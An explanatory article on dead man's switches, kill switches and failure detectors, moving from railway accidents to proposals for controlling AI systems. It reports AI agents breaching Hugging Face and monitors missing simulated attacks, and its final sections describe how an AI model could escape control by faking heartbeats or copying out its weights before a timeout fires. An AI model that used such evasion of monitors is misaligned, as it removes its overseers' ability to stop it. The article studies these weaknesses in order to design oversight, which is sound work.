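# Dead man's switches and distributed fail-safes for monitored systems

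## What a dead man's switch is

A dead man's switch is a mechanism that carries out a set response when an expected signal stops arriving. The classic example is the spring-loaded handle in the cab of an electric train. The driver holds it down, and if he faints or falls out, the spring pushes it up, which cuts the current and applies the brakes. The train stops unless the driver keeps holding the handle, so nobody has to notice that he has collapsed or give an order. Many lawn mowers have a similar switch, a bar that the user squeezes against the handle. Engineers have since applied the idea to computer networks and nuclear weapons, and some people now want to apply it to AI.

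The designs vary a lot, but all have the same four parts. The *sign of life* is the signal that must keep arriving to prevent the response, such as the pressure of a hand, a message, or a password typed in once a month. The *watcher* is the device, service or person that waits for it. The *timeout* is how long the signal can be absent before the watcher treats it as lost, and the *response* is what the watcher then does. On the train, the sign of life is the driver's grip, the watcher is a spring with an electrical contact, the timeout is close to zero, and the response is to cut the current and brake.

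The *monitored system* is the machine, program or person whose loss or escape from control the switch should detect. The *overseer* is whoever has the right to control that system and to approve its continued running.

### A weekly timer on a computer cluster

Suppose a company trains an AI model on a cluster of processors that gets all its power through one switch. A clockwork timer, like the one on an old oven but with a seven-day dial, holds the switch closed. Every Monday morning an engineer winds the dial back to seven. If she winds it early, on Saturday for example, the seven days start again from then. If nobody winds it in time, the dial reaches zero, the switch opens and the cluster loses power.

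The switch works even when everyone who could have pressed a button is asleep, locked out or wrong about what is going on. The timer has no network connection, so a program on the cluster can't send it messages, though it may well be able to send them to the engineer. The switch is also slow to act. If the company loses control of the model an hour after the Monday visit, the cluster can run for almost another week. A shorter timer would narrow that gap, but the cluster would then lose power whenever the engineer was too sick to reset it in time.

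A blackout caused by flu is a *false trigger*, a response when the company never lost control. A *missed trigger* is a real loss of control that sets off no response. The timer can also cause missed triggers if its clockwork jams. A dial stuck at three days never reaches zero, so the cluster keeps running until somebody checks.

### Kill switches and tripwires

A kill switch also stops a machine, but only when someone decides to use it. The red button on a factory wall does nothing until a person sees the danger and hits it. The decision can involve several steps, as it would under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary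 of Homeland Security could order them to do it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the process: the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, and issue an order. The company would then carry out the order as soon as practicable and confirm that it had done so. Homeland Security could not access the company's servers or trigger the switch itself.

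Someone has to discover an incident before the secretary can order anything. This is true even when the incident is an AI system hiding its actions from the people who monitor it, which is on the bill's list. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which also notes that the bill was still in committee in late November 2026.

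A tripwire doesn't need a person to notice the problem, but it does need a description of what to detect. A smoke detector is a tripwire, and so is the first half of a rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after a swarm of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff must then pause the training run or evaluation unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says that the monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the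 breach.

The second half of the rule works like a dead man's switch in that the run should stop if there is no all-clear. But a person still has to stop it (OpenAI says it wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases), and the half hour only starts after an alarm, so it never starts if an attack goes undetected.

Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results are weak evidence of how often monitors fail in ordinary use. Still, they are a good reason to want a mechanism that works without a description of the attack.

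Written lists of triggers leave gaps too. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model. The bill as worded might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it.

A dead man's switch fires unless it receives a report that all is well. It therefore needs no list of possible failures and no alarm, but it also fires whenever the reporting breaks down.

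### Which way the signal runs

The signal can travel in either direction. In one arrangement, the monitored system sends the signal to outside watchers. For example, a server might send a short automatic message, called a *heartbeat*, every ten seconds to a watcher in another building. When the heartbeats stop, the watcher pages an engineer, blocks the server's passwords, or cuts its power.

In the other arrangement the overseer sends and the monitored system needs what it receives. The overseer grants a *lease*, a permission that expires by itself, and keeps renewing it. When the renewals end, the system stops. The weekly timer is a lease in clockwork, and so is the "operating license" that the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 for AI chips. (The handle in the train cab fits both descriptions, a bit awkwardly. The driver's grip reports that the driver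 is well, and it is also the train's permission to move.)

Heartbeats and leases work differently when a cable is cut. With a heartbeat, the watcher detects that the signal has stopped, but the server is still running, and the response has to reach it by another route. With a lease, the system stops without receiving a message because its permission to run expires locally.

Despite that advantage, leases have a weakness. The part that counts down and cuts the power sits beside the system it should stop, where a capable program may be able to tamper with it. The part that watches for a heartbeat can instead be on another continent, under someone else's control. Neither arrangement stops a copy of the program that is already running on machines the switch can't reach.

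### What silence can mean

Whichever way the signal runs, its absence gives very little information about the cause. If the heartbeats from a data centre stop, an outside observer can't tell whether the server has crashed, a digger has cut a cable, the operator who should have typed in a code is in hospital, or an intruder or the AI model itself has taken over the machines and switched off the reporting.

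Ordinary causes are presumably far more common than takeovers. If, for illustration, crashes, cable faults and illness silenced a system fifty times a year and a takeover silenced it once in ten years, 500 of the 501 silences in that decade would have ordinary causes. If the watcher waited for someone to work out the cause, a person would be making the decision, and the device would be a kill switch again. A pure dead man's switch therefore acts on every silence, whatever the cause, so its designer needs a response that people can tolerate 500 times in order to have it work in the one takeover.

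### The handle in the cab

Railways encountered both kinds of error early. On a steam locomotive, the driver worked beside a fireman, who could usually stop the train in an emergency. Electric trains needed no fireman, so from the end of the nineteenth century the driver worked alone in the cab, as How It Works' *What is the dead man’s handle?* explains.

*The New York Subway*, a 1904 book in which the Interborough company described the equipment of its new line, gives an early account of the dead man's switch. If the motorman took his hand off the controller while the train was moving, the power went off and the brakes came on. The company called this a recent invention and claimed to be the first to use it in regular service. That claim deserves some caution because the company was writing about its own trains, but the book is strong evidence of what those trains carried in 1904. On trams,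 the device spread with the Birney car, a small American model run by one person.

In the version that How It Works describes, the driver pressed a flat knob on top of the controller, and the spring under it was weak enough for him to hold it down without effort. But a newspaper article from around 1920, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, complains that the spring was so strong that the slightest easing of the hand let the knob up. The air brakes then went on with a very loud noise and threw people out of their seats. More than one volunteer driver caused a false trigger like this during a railway strike.

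Pressing the button for hours was also tiresome, and that led one Newcastle driver to the opposite error. Heaton History Group's *Dead Man's Handle* (2015) recounts that William Skinner was bringing an electric train in from the coast in early August 1926 and had tied the button down with two handkerchiefs. After Heaton station he left the controls at full power, leaned out and struck his head on the ironwork of a bridge. The switch registered only whether the button was down, so the train ran on without him for more than a mile.

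The train also had a kill switch, a brake that the guard could apply from the rear. The guard was writing notes and looked up as the train entered Manors station at full speed. He applied the brake too late to avoid a goods train crossing the line ahead. Skinner was the only person who died.

The history group's article tells all this like a short story, including thoughts and sighs, but it lists the official accident report among its sources. The Evening Post's *Driverless Train* (1926), a cable report on the inquiry from the same month, also reports the essentials: the tied handle, the full power, the bridge, and five people injured.

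So a system can be completely out of control and still report on time. Skinner just wanted to rest his hand, not to do harm by defeating a safety device.

### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

Both the train handle and the weekly timer are attempts at *fail-safe* design, in which a fault leaves the system in its least harmful state. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines the term as "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when a failure occurs. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, in which a broken wire or failed relay made the signal show "stop" rather than "proceed". Designers usually achieve this by making the unpowered state the safe one.

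By that standard, the weekly timer is only partly fail-safe. A loose wire in the power switch safely stops the cluster, but a jammed dial leaves it running.

A *fail-deadly* design uses the same parts for the opposite purpose, so that losing the controller triggers retaliation. The simplest example is a bomb that explodes when the person holding the trigger lets go. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command had a system for its bombers that, once armed, would detonate the nuclear weapons on board if the aircraft dropped below a set height, most likely because an enemy had shot it down. A false trigger on such a bomber could destroy a city, whereas one on a train causes some bruises and a delay.

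### The proposal to put AI on a dead man's switch

In 2025 a proposal to build such switches into AI systems and the rules around them appeared on online AI safety forums. The switch could act on the power supply, the memory, the central computing hardware or the interfaces through which customers reach a model. The weekly timer is the simplest version. A more elaborate version would use encryption to lock a model's processing and memory if nobody reset the switch within a week, leaving on only what was needed to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

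The main reason in favour is that nobody has to detect the danger and react to it in time. The other reasons have more to do with persuasion:

- People already argue for an off-switch for AI, and transport and nuclear technology already use the automatic kind.
- Investors and executives who trust their own models should not mind a switch that they expect never to fire, and if it fires by mistake they can reset it.
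- The same logic works for regulation. AI laboratories that would never accept a compulsory yearly pause and audit might agree in advance to an audit within a month of a major accident.

The audit rule is a tripwire rather than a dead man's switch, because a named event triggers it. The nuclear precedent only partly supports using these switches, since some of its best-known examples are fail-deadly. The argument about investors omits false triggers. Even if a company has perfect faith in its model, flu or a cut cable could set off the switch, and an idle cluster is expensive.

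A related suggestion from the same year was to run AI on batteries that people have to recharge. Large models use too much power for this to be practical. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took an estimated 1.6 megawatts continuously for about a month, and a large commercial battery pack of 3.9 megawatt-hours would have lasted less than two and a half hours. A more workable variant puts only the login servers on batteries. When the batteries run down, nobody can reach the model from outside, although the model still has power.

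Critics of the dead man's switch objected that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would find a way round it. Defenders agree, but they want the switch for the less capable systems that come before, because they think today's AI cannot hide all of its deception from people. Anthropic's 40 simulated attacks suggest that it can hide some. Another objection was that whoever holds the reset could blackmail an AI system that had some drive to preserve itself, by threatening to shut it down unless it did as they asked.

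A more ordinary difficulty is the reset itself. The overseer doesn't have to raise the alarm, but an engineer still winds the dial every Monday, and presumably she should check whether the model has gone wrong before she does. If she relies on the same monitors that a tripwire would use, she will reset the switch on schedule during any attack those monitors miss. If she checks nothing, the reset shows that an engineer was present but gives no evidence about the model.

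## The sign of life and what it proves

When the engineer winds the dial on Monday, the timer receives only the turn of the dial. The effect would be the same if a cleaner wound it, or if somebody forced the engineer to. A sign of life can be evidence that something is running, that an authorised person is in control, or that the system is behaving as intended. Most show only that something is running. Engineers have developed signals that rule out various ways of fooling a switch, but even the best give little evidence about whether the system is behaving as intended.

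### A pedal and the weight of a leg

A held handle or pedal shows that something is pressing on it. It detects when a driver falls out of the cab, but not when he has tied the button down with handkerchiefs, as William Skinner had in 1926. Designers can make this harder by requiring pressure within a set range. The Tangara, an electric train that entered service in New South Wales in 1988, had a pedal that the driver had to keep in a middle position. Pressing too hard or too lightly cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. Alternatively, the driver could keep the train moving by holding a twist-grip on the power lever.

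On 31 January 2003 a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. It accelerated at full power for most of the next two kilometres and entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h. All four cars rolled over. The driver and six passengers died, and the other 42 people on board were injured.

The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station, possibly because of his heart. Railway Gazette reports that the interim findings of a Special Commission of Inquiry attributed this to a cardiac arrest. Nobody had switched on the train's two data loggers, so investigators reconstructed the journey from signal records, tests and computer simulations. They also thought that, without the medical evidence, there would still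 be a strong case for fatigue and brief lapses into sleep. The pedal should have stopped the train whether the driver was incapacitated or asleep.

The driver weighed about 118 kg, and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in place. On the trains that investigators measured, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, but it did not release until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg object. A driver had to push deliberately to set the pedal, but a resting leg could then hold it in place.

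To test this, three police officers of the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious in a train simulator. They could hold the pedal with both feet forward, or with one foot and their legs crossed, without wedging a knee or shoe against anything. The investigators confirmed some of these results in a real train. An unconscious driver could also keep the twist-grip turned, though not reliably.

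The pedal's parts worked correctly when investigators tested them after the crash. The problem was the inspection the railway did every 90 days, in which an engineer pressed the pedal with a foot until a light came on. This showed that a person could give the signal, but not that the signal would stop if the person collapsed.

The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the weakness for more than 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor wrote that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer at first could not reproduce the effect. In March 1991 it accepted that the effect was theoretically possible, but only for a driver who weighed more than 115 kg. Studies and risk assessments followed, but nobody fixed the pedal. An expert panel, whose review is included in *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident Final Report*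 (McInerney, 2005), found major deficiencies in how the authority had identified hazards and assessed risks.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose, by wedging the stick of a red signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found marks consistent with such a stick in the rear cab of the crashed train and in all 29 other cars sampled at random. In eight of the cars, somebody had added a gum-like substance to give the stick more grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely cause. There was no evidence that the Waterfall driver had done this. Drivers had also complained that using the system caused injuries similar to repetitive strain injury. Like Skinner's tired hand, this suggests that people will find a way round a sign of life that is uncomfortable to give.

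The guard at the rear had an emergency brake, as on Skinner's train, and again it didn't help. Nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train, and trains often ran fast on that stretch. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place.

### Asking the driver to respond

A vigilance control requires the driver to do something at intervals, because a leg or a stick can press steadily but can't respond to a buzzer. After a wait, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and then applies the brakes if the driver still hasn't responded. In a *task-linked* version, ordinary driving actions such as changing the power setting also count as responses, so a busy driver gets fewer interruptions.

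This rules out anything that stays still, including the flag stick and an unconscious driver. The Tangara had no vigilance control, although several other types of train in the state did. The NSW Ministry of Transport estimated that the train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver's last probable action, applying full power. A study for the commission concluded that the vigilance control on the state's double-deck intercity trains would have braked the Tangara in time. The train needed to slow by only about 10 km/h to get below the speed at which it would overturn.

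But on another stretch of track a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle, so the ministry didn't consider vigilance control a completely reliable substitute for the pedal. A pedal acts as soon as the driver lets go, whereas a vigilance control acts only after a missed response. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, suggested in its report on another accident that vigilance controls might work less well on busy city railways because of the dense traffic and the drivers' workload.

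A response doesn't prove that a driver is alert, since drivers can presumably learn to press a button out of habit while distracted or half asleep. Global Railway Review's *ATSB*, an article on a train collision, reports that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau called for better ways to detect drivers who are tired or not paying attention.

### What the inquiries recommended

The ministry's investigators recommended that operators remove anything in the cab that could hold a pedal down, and that the State Rail Authority urgently fix the Tangara pedal for drivers over 110 kg. They also called for stricter medical standards and for research into tamper-proof ways to monitor a driver's alertness continuously.

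The Special Commission went further and demanded that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against a driver's incapacitation, according to *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018) by ONRSR, the national rail safety regulator. The government replied that the state's passenger trains already had at least two of three devices: a dead man's control, a vigilance control and a train stop, which brakes a train that passes a red signal. The exception was one older class, on which the guard would ride with the driver until new trains arrived. The regulator lists the recommendation as implemented.

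Counting the devices may overstate the protection, though. ARTC, a company that manages track in New South Wales, still listed a dead man's control plus a train stop as one of the accepted systems in its *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), alongside another that added task-linked vigilance. A train stop doesn't stop a train that speeds through green signals, so if the driver's legs hold the pedal down on a clear line, neither device will slow the train before a curve.

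The commission also recommended automatic train protection, which compares the train's speed and position with what is allowed and brakes the train if it goes too fast. This works whether the driver is dead, asleep or in a hurry, but it requires equipment on the trains and along the track. ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020) shows that this recommendation was one of only two out of 177 still open in March 2020, even though the regulator had accepted a simpler version four years earlier. Fitting it to the Tangaras was forecast for September 2022, more than 19 years after the accident.

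### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

The computer equivalent of the held pedal is a plain heartbeat, a repeated message such as "server 12 running". If it keeps arriving, server 12 probably has power and a working network connection, and the small program that sends the message probably hasn't crashed, but the main program may have frozen an hour ago. A heartbeat is more useful if the main program sends it only after finishing a piece of real work, which is the same idea as task-linked vigilance.

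A *watchdog timer* is a counter inside a computer, usually in a separate circuit, that restarts the machine when it reaches zero. The program has to keep resetting the counter, so if the program freezes, the counter runs out and the computer restarts.

A simple watchdog doesn't detect a program that is stuck in a loop containing the reset instruction. Such a program may reset the counter thousands of times a second while doing nothing useful. A *windowed* watchdog also rejects resets that come too early. For example, it might accept a reset only between 80 and 120 milliseconds after the last one, and otherwise restart the computer. Similarly, the Tangara pedal rejected too much pressure as well as too little.

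A windowed watchdog catches programs that run much too slowly or much too fast, but not a program that produces wrong answers at the right speed. It is meant for accidents and works well for them, but it offers little protection against an intruder, who can measure the interval and send resets on time.

### A question with a new answer each time

Suppose an intruder records a data centre's heartbeats for a day, disconnects the real machines and plays the recording to the watcher. Every message is genuine, so the watcher can't detect the substitution. Timestamping the messages doesn't help much if the intruder can edit them.

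The watcher can detect a replayed recording by sending a different number each time, called a *nonce*, and requiring the machine to send it back. An old recording contains old numbers, so it fails. Anyone who can read the new number can return it, though, so the watcher knows that somebody answered just now but not who.

A *digital signature* fixes this with a pair of linked keys. The machine keeps a private key secret and uses it to calculate its reply. Anyone can use the matching public key to check replies, but not to make them.

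In a toy version with small numbers, the private key is 7. To sign a nonce, the machine raises it to the power of 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. The watcher then applies the public rule, which is to cube the reply, divide by 33 and check that the remainder equals the nonce.

On Monday the watcher sends the nonce 5. The machine calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and replies with the remainder, 14. The watcher calculates 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the nonce, so the reply is good. On Tuesday the watcher sends 8, and an intruder who recorded Monday's exchange replies with 14.

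| Exchange | Nonce | Reply | Remainder of reply³ ÷ 33 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, real machine | 5 | 14 | 5 | accept |
| Tuesday, intruder with Monday's reply | 8 | 14 | 5 | reject |
| Tuesday, real machine | 8 | 2 | 8 | accept |

The old reply still passes the check for the old nonce, but the watcher now uses a different one. The arithmetic works because raising a number to the 7th power and then raising the result to the 3rd is the same as raising the number to the 21st. For every whole number from 0 to 32, dividing its 21st power by 33 leaves the original number as the remainder.

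With numbers this small, the intruder could try all 33 possible replies. He could also work out the private key because 33 is 3 times 11. Real systems of this type (called RSA, after its three inventors) use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them on an ordinary computer. They also sign a condensed version of a whole message, which can contain the nonce, the machine's name and other details.

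The nonces have to be unpredictable as well as new. If the watcher counted upwards, an intruder who controlled the machine for an hour could have it sign the next thousand numbers and use the replies later. The watcher also has to cancel each nonce once it is answered or expires. *Cryptographic Hardware Watchdog*, a Microsoft patent (Thom, Telfer and colleagues, 2022), describes a lease that reverses the exchange. The computer issues the nonce, and only an answer made from the current nonce resets the timer that would otherwise restart the computer.

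A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key answered recently. It doesn't prove that the right machine answered, since an intruder may have copied the key, for example. Designers can make copying much harder by keeping the key in a separate chip that signs messages but never reveals the key. But an intruder who takes over the machine around the chip may not need a copy, because he can pass each nonce to the chip and send back a valid signature.

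### A signed list of the software

*Attestation* is meant to close that gap with a signed report of which software is running. When the machine starts, a protected part of the hardware calculates a fingerprint of each program before letting it run. The fingerprint is a fixed-length number that changes completely if even one character of the program changes. The watcher sends a nonce, and the hardware signs a message containing the nonce and the fingerprints. The watcher then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

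In an AI data centre, the list could include the model's weights file. If somebody swapped the approved model for another or retrained it slightly, the file's fingerprint would no longer match. A match is much stronger evidence than a heartbeat, although the watcher has to trust the hardware's maker.

Many systems take a program's fingerprint when it loads, so they may miss an attack that changes the program in memory afterwards. Approved software can also contain a flaw that nobody knew about when they approved it.

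Attestation has a more basic problem with AI models, because the same weights can produce helpful code in response to one request and an attack on a server in response to another. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, attestation would presumably have shown that OpenAI was running the model it meant to run, even though the company had not intended the break-in.

### Running, controlled or behaving

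A system can behave badly while its operator is in control, or behave well when no one is. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, 77 of 209 trains on the track before the Waterfall curve in the last week of January 2003 had average speeds they could not have reached without breaking the speed limits. Presumably nearly all of those drivers were awake and in control. A train with automatic protection could also stay within the limit for some time after its driver had collapsed.

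The same thing can happen with the weekly timer. The company could replace the dial with a lock that accepts only the engineer's signature. That would rule out the cleaner and provide decent evidence that an authorised person had approved another week. It would not show whether she had approved it freely, or whether the model still followed her instructions.

Evidence of good behaviour has to come from something other than the sign of life, because somebody must first define good behaviour. On a railway, much of that definition is the speed limit at each point on the track. For an AI agent that writes software, answers email and uses the internet, nobody has a complete equivalent. The company can limit what the agent may connect to, give it test tasks, or have people review a sample of its work, and allow the reset only if the results look fine. These checks are useful, but like a tripwire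 they detect only the kinds of bad behaviour that somebody thought to look for.

A cautious company might cut power to the cluster if any of the three signals went missing: the heartbeat from the machines, the engineer's signature or a pass on the behavioural checks. This would catch more real losses of control, but more ordinary faults could also cause a blackout. If each signal failed by mistake once a year, at different times, the company would have three false triggers a year instead of one.

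## The timer: how long a silence counts as loss

How often the switch triggers by mistake depends partly on how long the watcher waits for a signal. As with the weekly timer, a shorter wait causes more false triggers, while a longer one gives an escaped system more time. No timeout avoids both problems, but some ways of counting the silence are better than others.

### Dead or just slow

A server can go silent because it crashed, because a cable was cut, or because it is healthy but its messages are delayed in a network queue. If nothing limits how long a message can take, no timeout can separate a dead server from a slow one, because a message could always arrive after the deadline.

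In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg worked out what a group of computers can still achieve when there is no limit on message delays, clock errors or the time a computer needs for a single step. Under these conditions, a crashed program looks just like one that is "very slow". Other computer scientists had already proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee that such a group will agree on even a single value if one computer might crash. The reason, Phan-Ba explains in *A literature review of failure detection* (2015), is that the other computers can't tell whether the silent one has failed or will still answer.

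Chandra and Toueg got around this by allowing mistakes. An *unreliable failure detector* keeps a list of machines it "suspects" of having crashed, and it can add a healthy machine by mistake and remove it later. They described such detectors by two properties. Completeness means that a crashed machine eventually ends up on the list for good, and accuracy limits how often healthy machines are added. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that suspects every machine is complete and one that suspects none is accurate. In the simplest version they describe, when a late message shows that a suspicion was wrong, the detector removes the machine from the list and lengthens its timeout. In many real networks, the timeout eventually becomes long enough for the mistakes to stop, at least for a while.

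A dead man's switch often can't undo a mistake like this, because a late heartbeat doesn't restore the power. It is closer to Isis, an earlier toolkit for distributed programs, which forced any program it wrongly suspected to crash, so that to the other programs its detector was never wrong. Likewise, after a switch cuts the power, the overseer can be fairly sure that the silent machines have stopped, but some of them will have been working properly until then.

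The watcher could instead poll each machine, as in the exchange of nonces described earlier. According to Phan-Ba, the machine then needs no clock of its own, but polling takes twice as many messages. Polling doesn't solve the problem either, since a reply can be as slow as a heartbeat.

### Three measures

A detector that needs an hour to notice a crash can still be complete in Chandra and Toueg's sense. That is no use to anyone with a deadline, so in 2000 Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed three measures with numbers attached:

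- *Detection time* runs from the crash until the watcher suspects the machine for good.
- *Mistake recurrence time* runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- *Mistake duration* is how long a false suspicion lasts before a heartbeat corrects it.

Measuring a watcher's accuracy takes two numbers, because the percentage of time it is right doesn't show how often it makes mistakes. Suppose one watcher falsely suspects a healthy server for 4 minutes in every 16, and another does so for 1 minute in every 4. Both are right three quarters of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. The difference hardly matters if a suspicion only turns a light red on somebody's screen, but the second watcher is far worse if each suspicion shuts down a cluster. The outage lasts until someone restarts the cluster, which may take hours even if the missing heartbeat arrives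 a second later.

### When the countdown starts

Most people would probably build the timer so that each heartbeat restarts it. Chen and colleagues found two faults in this common design.

Suppose a server sends a heartbeat every minute and the timer is set to 3 minutes 10 seconds. The server sends its last heartbeat at 12:00 and crashes immediately. The network is busy, so the message takes two minutes to arrive. The timer restarts when it arrives at 12:02 and runs out at 12:05:10, more than five minutes after the crash. Without the network delay, it would have run out at 12:03:10.

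The other fault affects healthy machines. If the 12:00 heartbeat arrives unusually fast, after one second, the timer will run out at 12:03:11. If it takes five seconds, the timer will run out at 12:03:15. Suppose the network loses the next two heartbeats and the one sent at 12:03 takes 12 seconds. It arrives at 12:03:12, which is too late in the first case but in time in the second, purely because of how fast the 12:00 heartbeat travelled.

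Chen and colleagues replaced the restarting timer with fixed deadlines, which they called *freshness points*. The server numbers its heartbeats and sends one every η (eta) minutes. Each has a deadline δ (delta) minutes after its sending time. If neither that heartbeat nor any later one has arrived by the deadline, the watcher suspects the server.

With η at 1 minute and δ at 2 minutes 10 seconds, the slow heartbeat sent right before the 12:00 crash arrives at 12:02, just before its deadline, so the watcher does nothing yet. The next heartbeat would have left at 12:01, with a deadline of 12:03:10. No heartbeat sent at 12:01 or later has arrived by then, so the watcher suspects the server 3 minutes 10 seconds after the crash. Detection never takes longer than η + δ, however slow the network is, because the next heartbeat is due at most η after the crash and its deadline is δ after that.

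Among all detectors with the same heartbeat rate and limit on detection time, this one is most likely to be right about a healthy machine at a random moment. The watcher needs to know when each heartbeat was due to be sent. The basic version requires synchronised clocks, but Chen also developed a version that doesn't.

### One lost heartbeat in a hundred

With these settings, the switch triggers after three missed heartbeats, because the server has time to send three before each deadline and any one of them prevents the trigger. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats and each loss is independent, the chance of losing three particular heartbeats is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A false trigger happens when one heartbeat arrives and the next three don't, which has a probability of 0.99 in a million each minute. The average wait for a false trigger is therefore about 1.01 million minutes,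 or 1.9 years.

| Misses before the trigger | Average time between false triggers | Longest detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 1 min 10 s |
| 2 | 7 days | 2 min 10 s |
| 3 | 1.9 years | 3 min 10 s |
| 4 | 192 years | 4 min 10 s |
| 5 | 19,000 years | 5 min 10 s |

Waiting for one more miss adds a minute's delay and makes false triggers a hundred times rarer, which seems worthwhile. Chen and colleagues got a similar result in an example with a network that lost 1% of messages and delivered the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. They wanted to detect a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month and correct it within a minute on average. Their method gave a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, with a deadline 20.03 seconds after each was sent, which again means three misses before triggering.

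But the 19,000-year figure is unrealistic. If the connection fails completely for ten minutes once a month, perhaps because somebody is replacing a router, the watcher misses ten heartbeats in a row and the switch fires whether the rule is three misses or five. That adds twelve false triggers a year under either rule, so it makes almost no difference that the rules would otherwise average 1.9 and 19,000 years between false triggers.

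Real networks often lose messages in bursts. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent nearly 6 million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over one week, about ten a second, for *The φ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004). The network lost only 0.4% of them. If those losses had been independent, three heartbeats in a row would have been lost about once every three weeks. Instead, the losses came in 814 bursts, of which 48 were more than 25 heartbeats long. The longest was 1,093 heartbeats and lasted about two minutes.

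Sending heartbeats less often helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues note that losses are independent in practice only if the heartbeats are far enough apart, and at one a minute even that longest burst would have removed only about two heartbeats. To tolerate a ten-minute outage, though, the rule would still have to be eleven misses in a row. A monthly outage would then set off the switch only if the network also lost the heartbeat just before or just after it. The chance of that is about 2% each time, or about one false trigger every four years.

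### What a minute is worth

Whether eleven misses is a sensible rule depends on what goes wrong during the extra minutes. Suppose each false trigger costs a company $100,000 in lost computing time, and the company really loses control of the system once in ten years.

| Rule | False triggers in ten years | Their cost | Delay in the one real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses | 125 | $12.5 million | 3 minutes |
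| 5 misses | 120 | $12 million | 5 minutes |
| 11 misses | 2.4 | $0.24 million | 11 minutes |

The three-miss rule costs about $12.3 million more in false triggers than the eleven-miss rule and saves eight minutes in the real emergency, so it is worth having only if a minute without control costs more than about $1.5 million. The five-miss rule is never the cheapest of the three. It adds two minutes of delay to the three-miss rule and prevents only five of 125 false triggers, because nearly all of them come from outages that last longer than five misses. A timeout should therefore be long enough to outlast the common outages, or else be kept short to limit the delay.

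Nobody knows the harm from a minute without control this precisely, and for an AI system the guesses could differ by a factor of a thousand. The number of real losses is just as uncertain. The calculation is still useful because designers have to write down their guesses to do it.

It also leaves out the effect on the staff. If a switch shuts down the company every month, someone will presumably find a way to bypass it, as happened when William Skinner's handle was held down. The company may do better to deal with the outages themselves, for instance by sending heartbeats over two separate connections or requiring several watchers to agree before the switch acts.

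### The head start

The timeout also gives a system that has escaped control time to act before the switch responds. The harm from a delay may not grow steadily with its length. At Waterfall, the train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver's last probable action, so a two-minute timeout would have been too long to help, and a three-minute timeout would have been no worse.

For an AI model, the deadline might be the moment it finishes copying its weights to a machine outside the company's control. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. If the model stops the heartbeats as it starts copying, a limit of 3 minutes 10 seconds stops it after about a quarter of the weights have been sent, and the eleven-miss rule stops it after about 84%. The weekly timer could leave it enough time for more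 than 700 copies. Slowing the connection out of the building would lengthen the safe timeout for all of these switches, and might cost less than dealing with a hundred false triggers.

A slow response makes the head start longer than the timeout. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines. By default, Kubernetes waits 40 seconds before it marks a silent machine as unreachable, then another 300 seconds before it starts to remove the software assigned to that machine. A machine that has only lost its connection can therefore keep running that software for nearly six minutes, even though the central records list it as unreachable after the first 40 seconds. This delay is reasonable for a web shop, because it avoids moving everything after a brief fault, but it may be too long for a switch meant to contain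 something.

All of these figures count from when the heartbeats stop. If a model keeps sending heartbeats while it copies itself, the timer never starts, whatever its setting.

### Timeouts that adjust themselves

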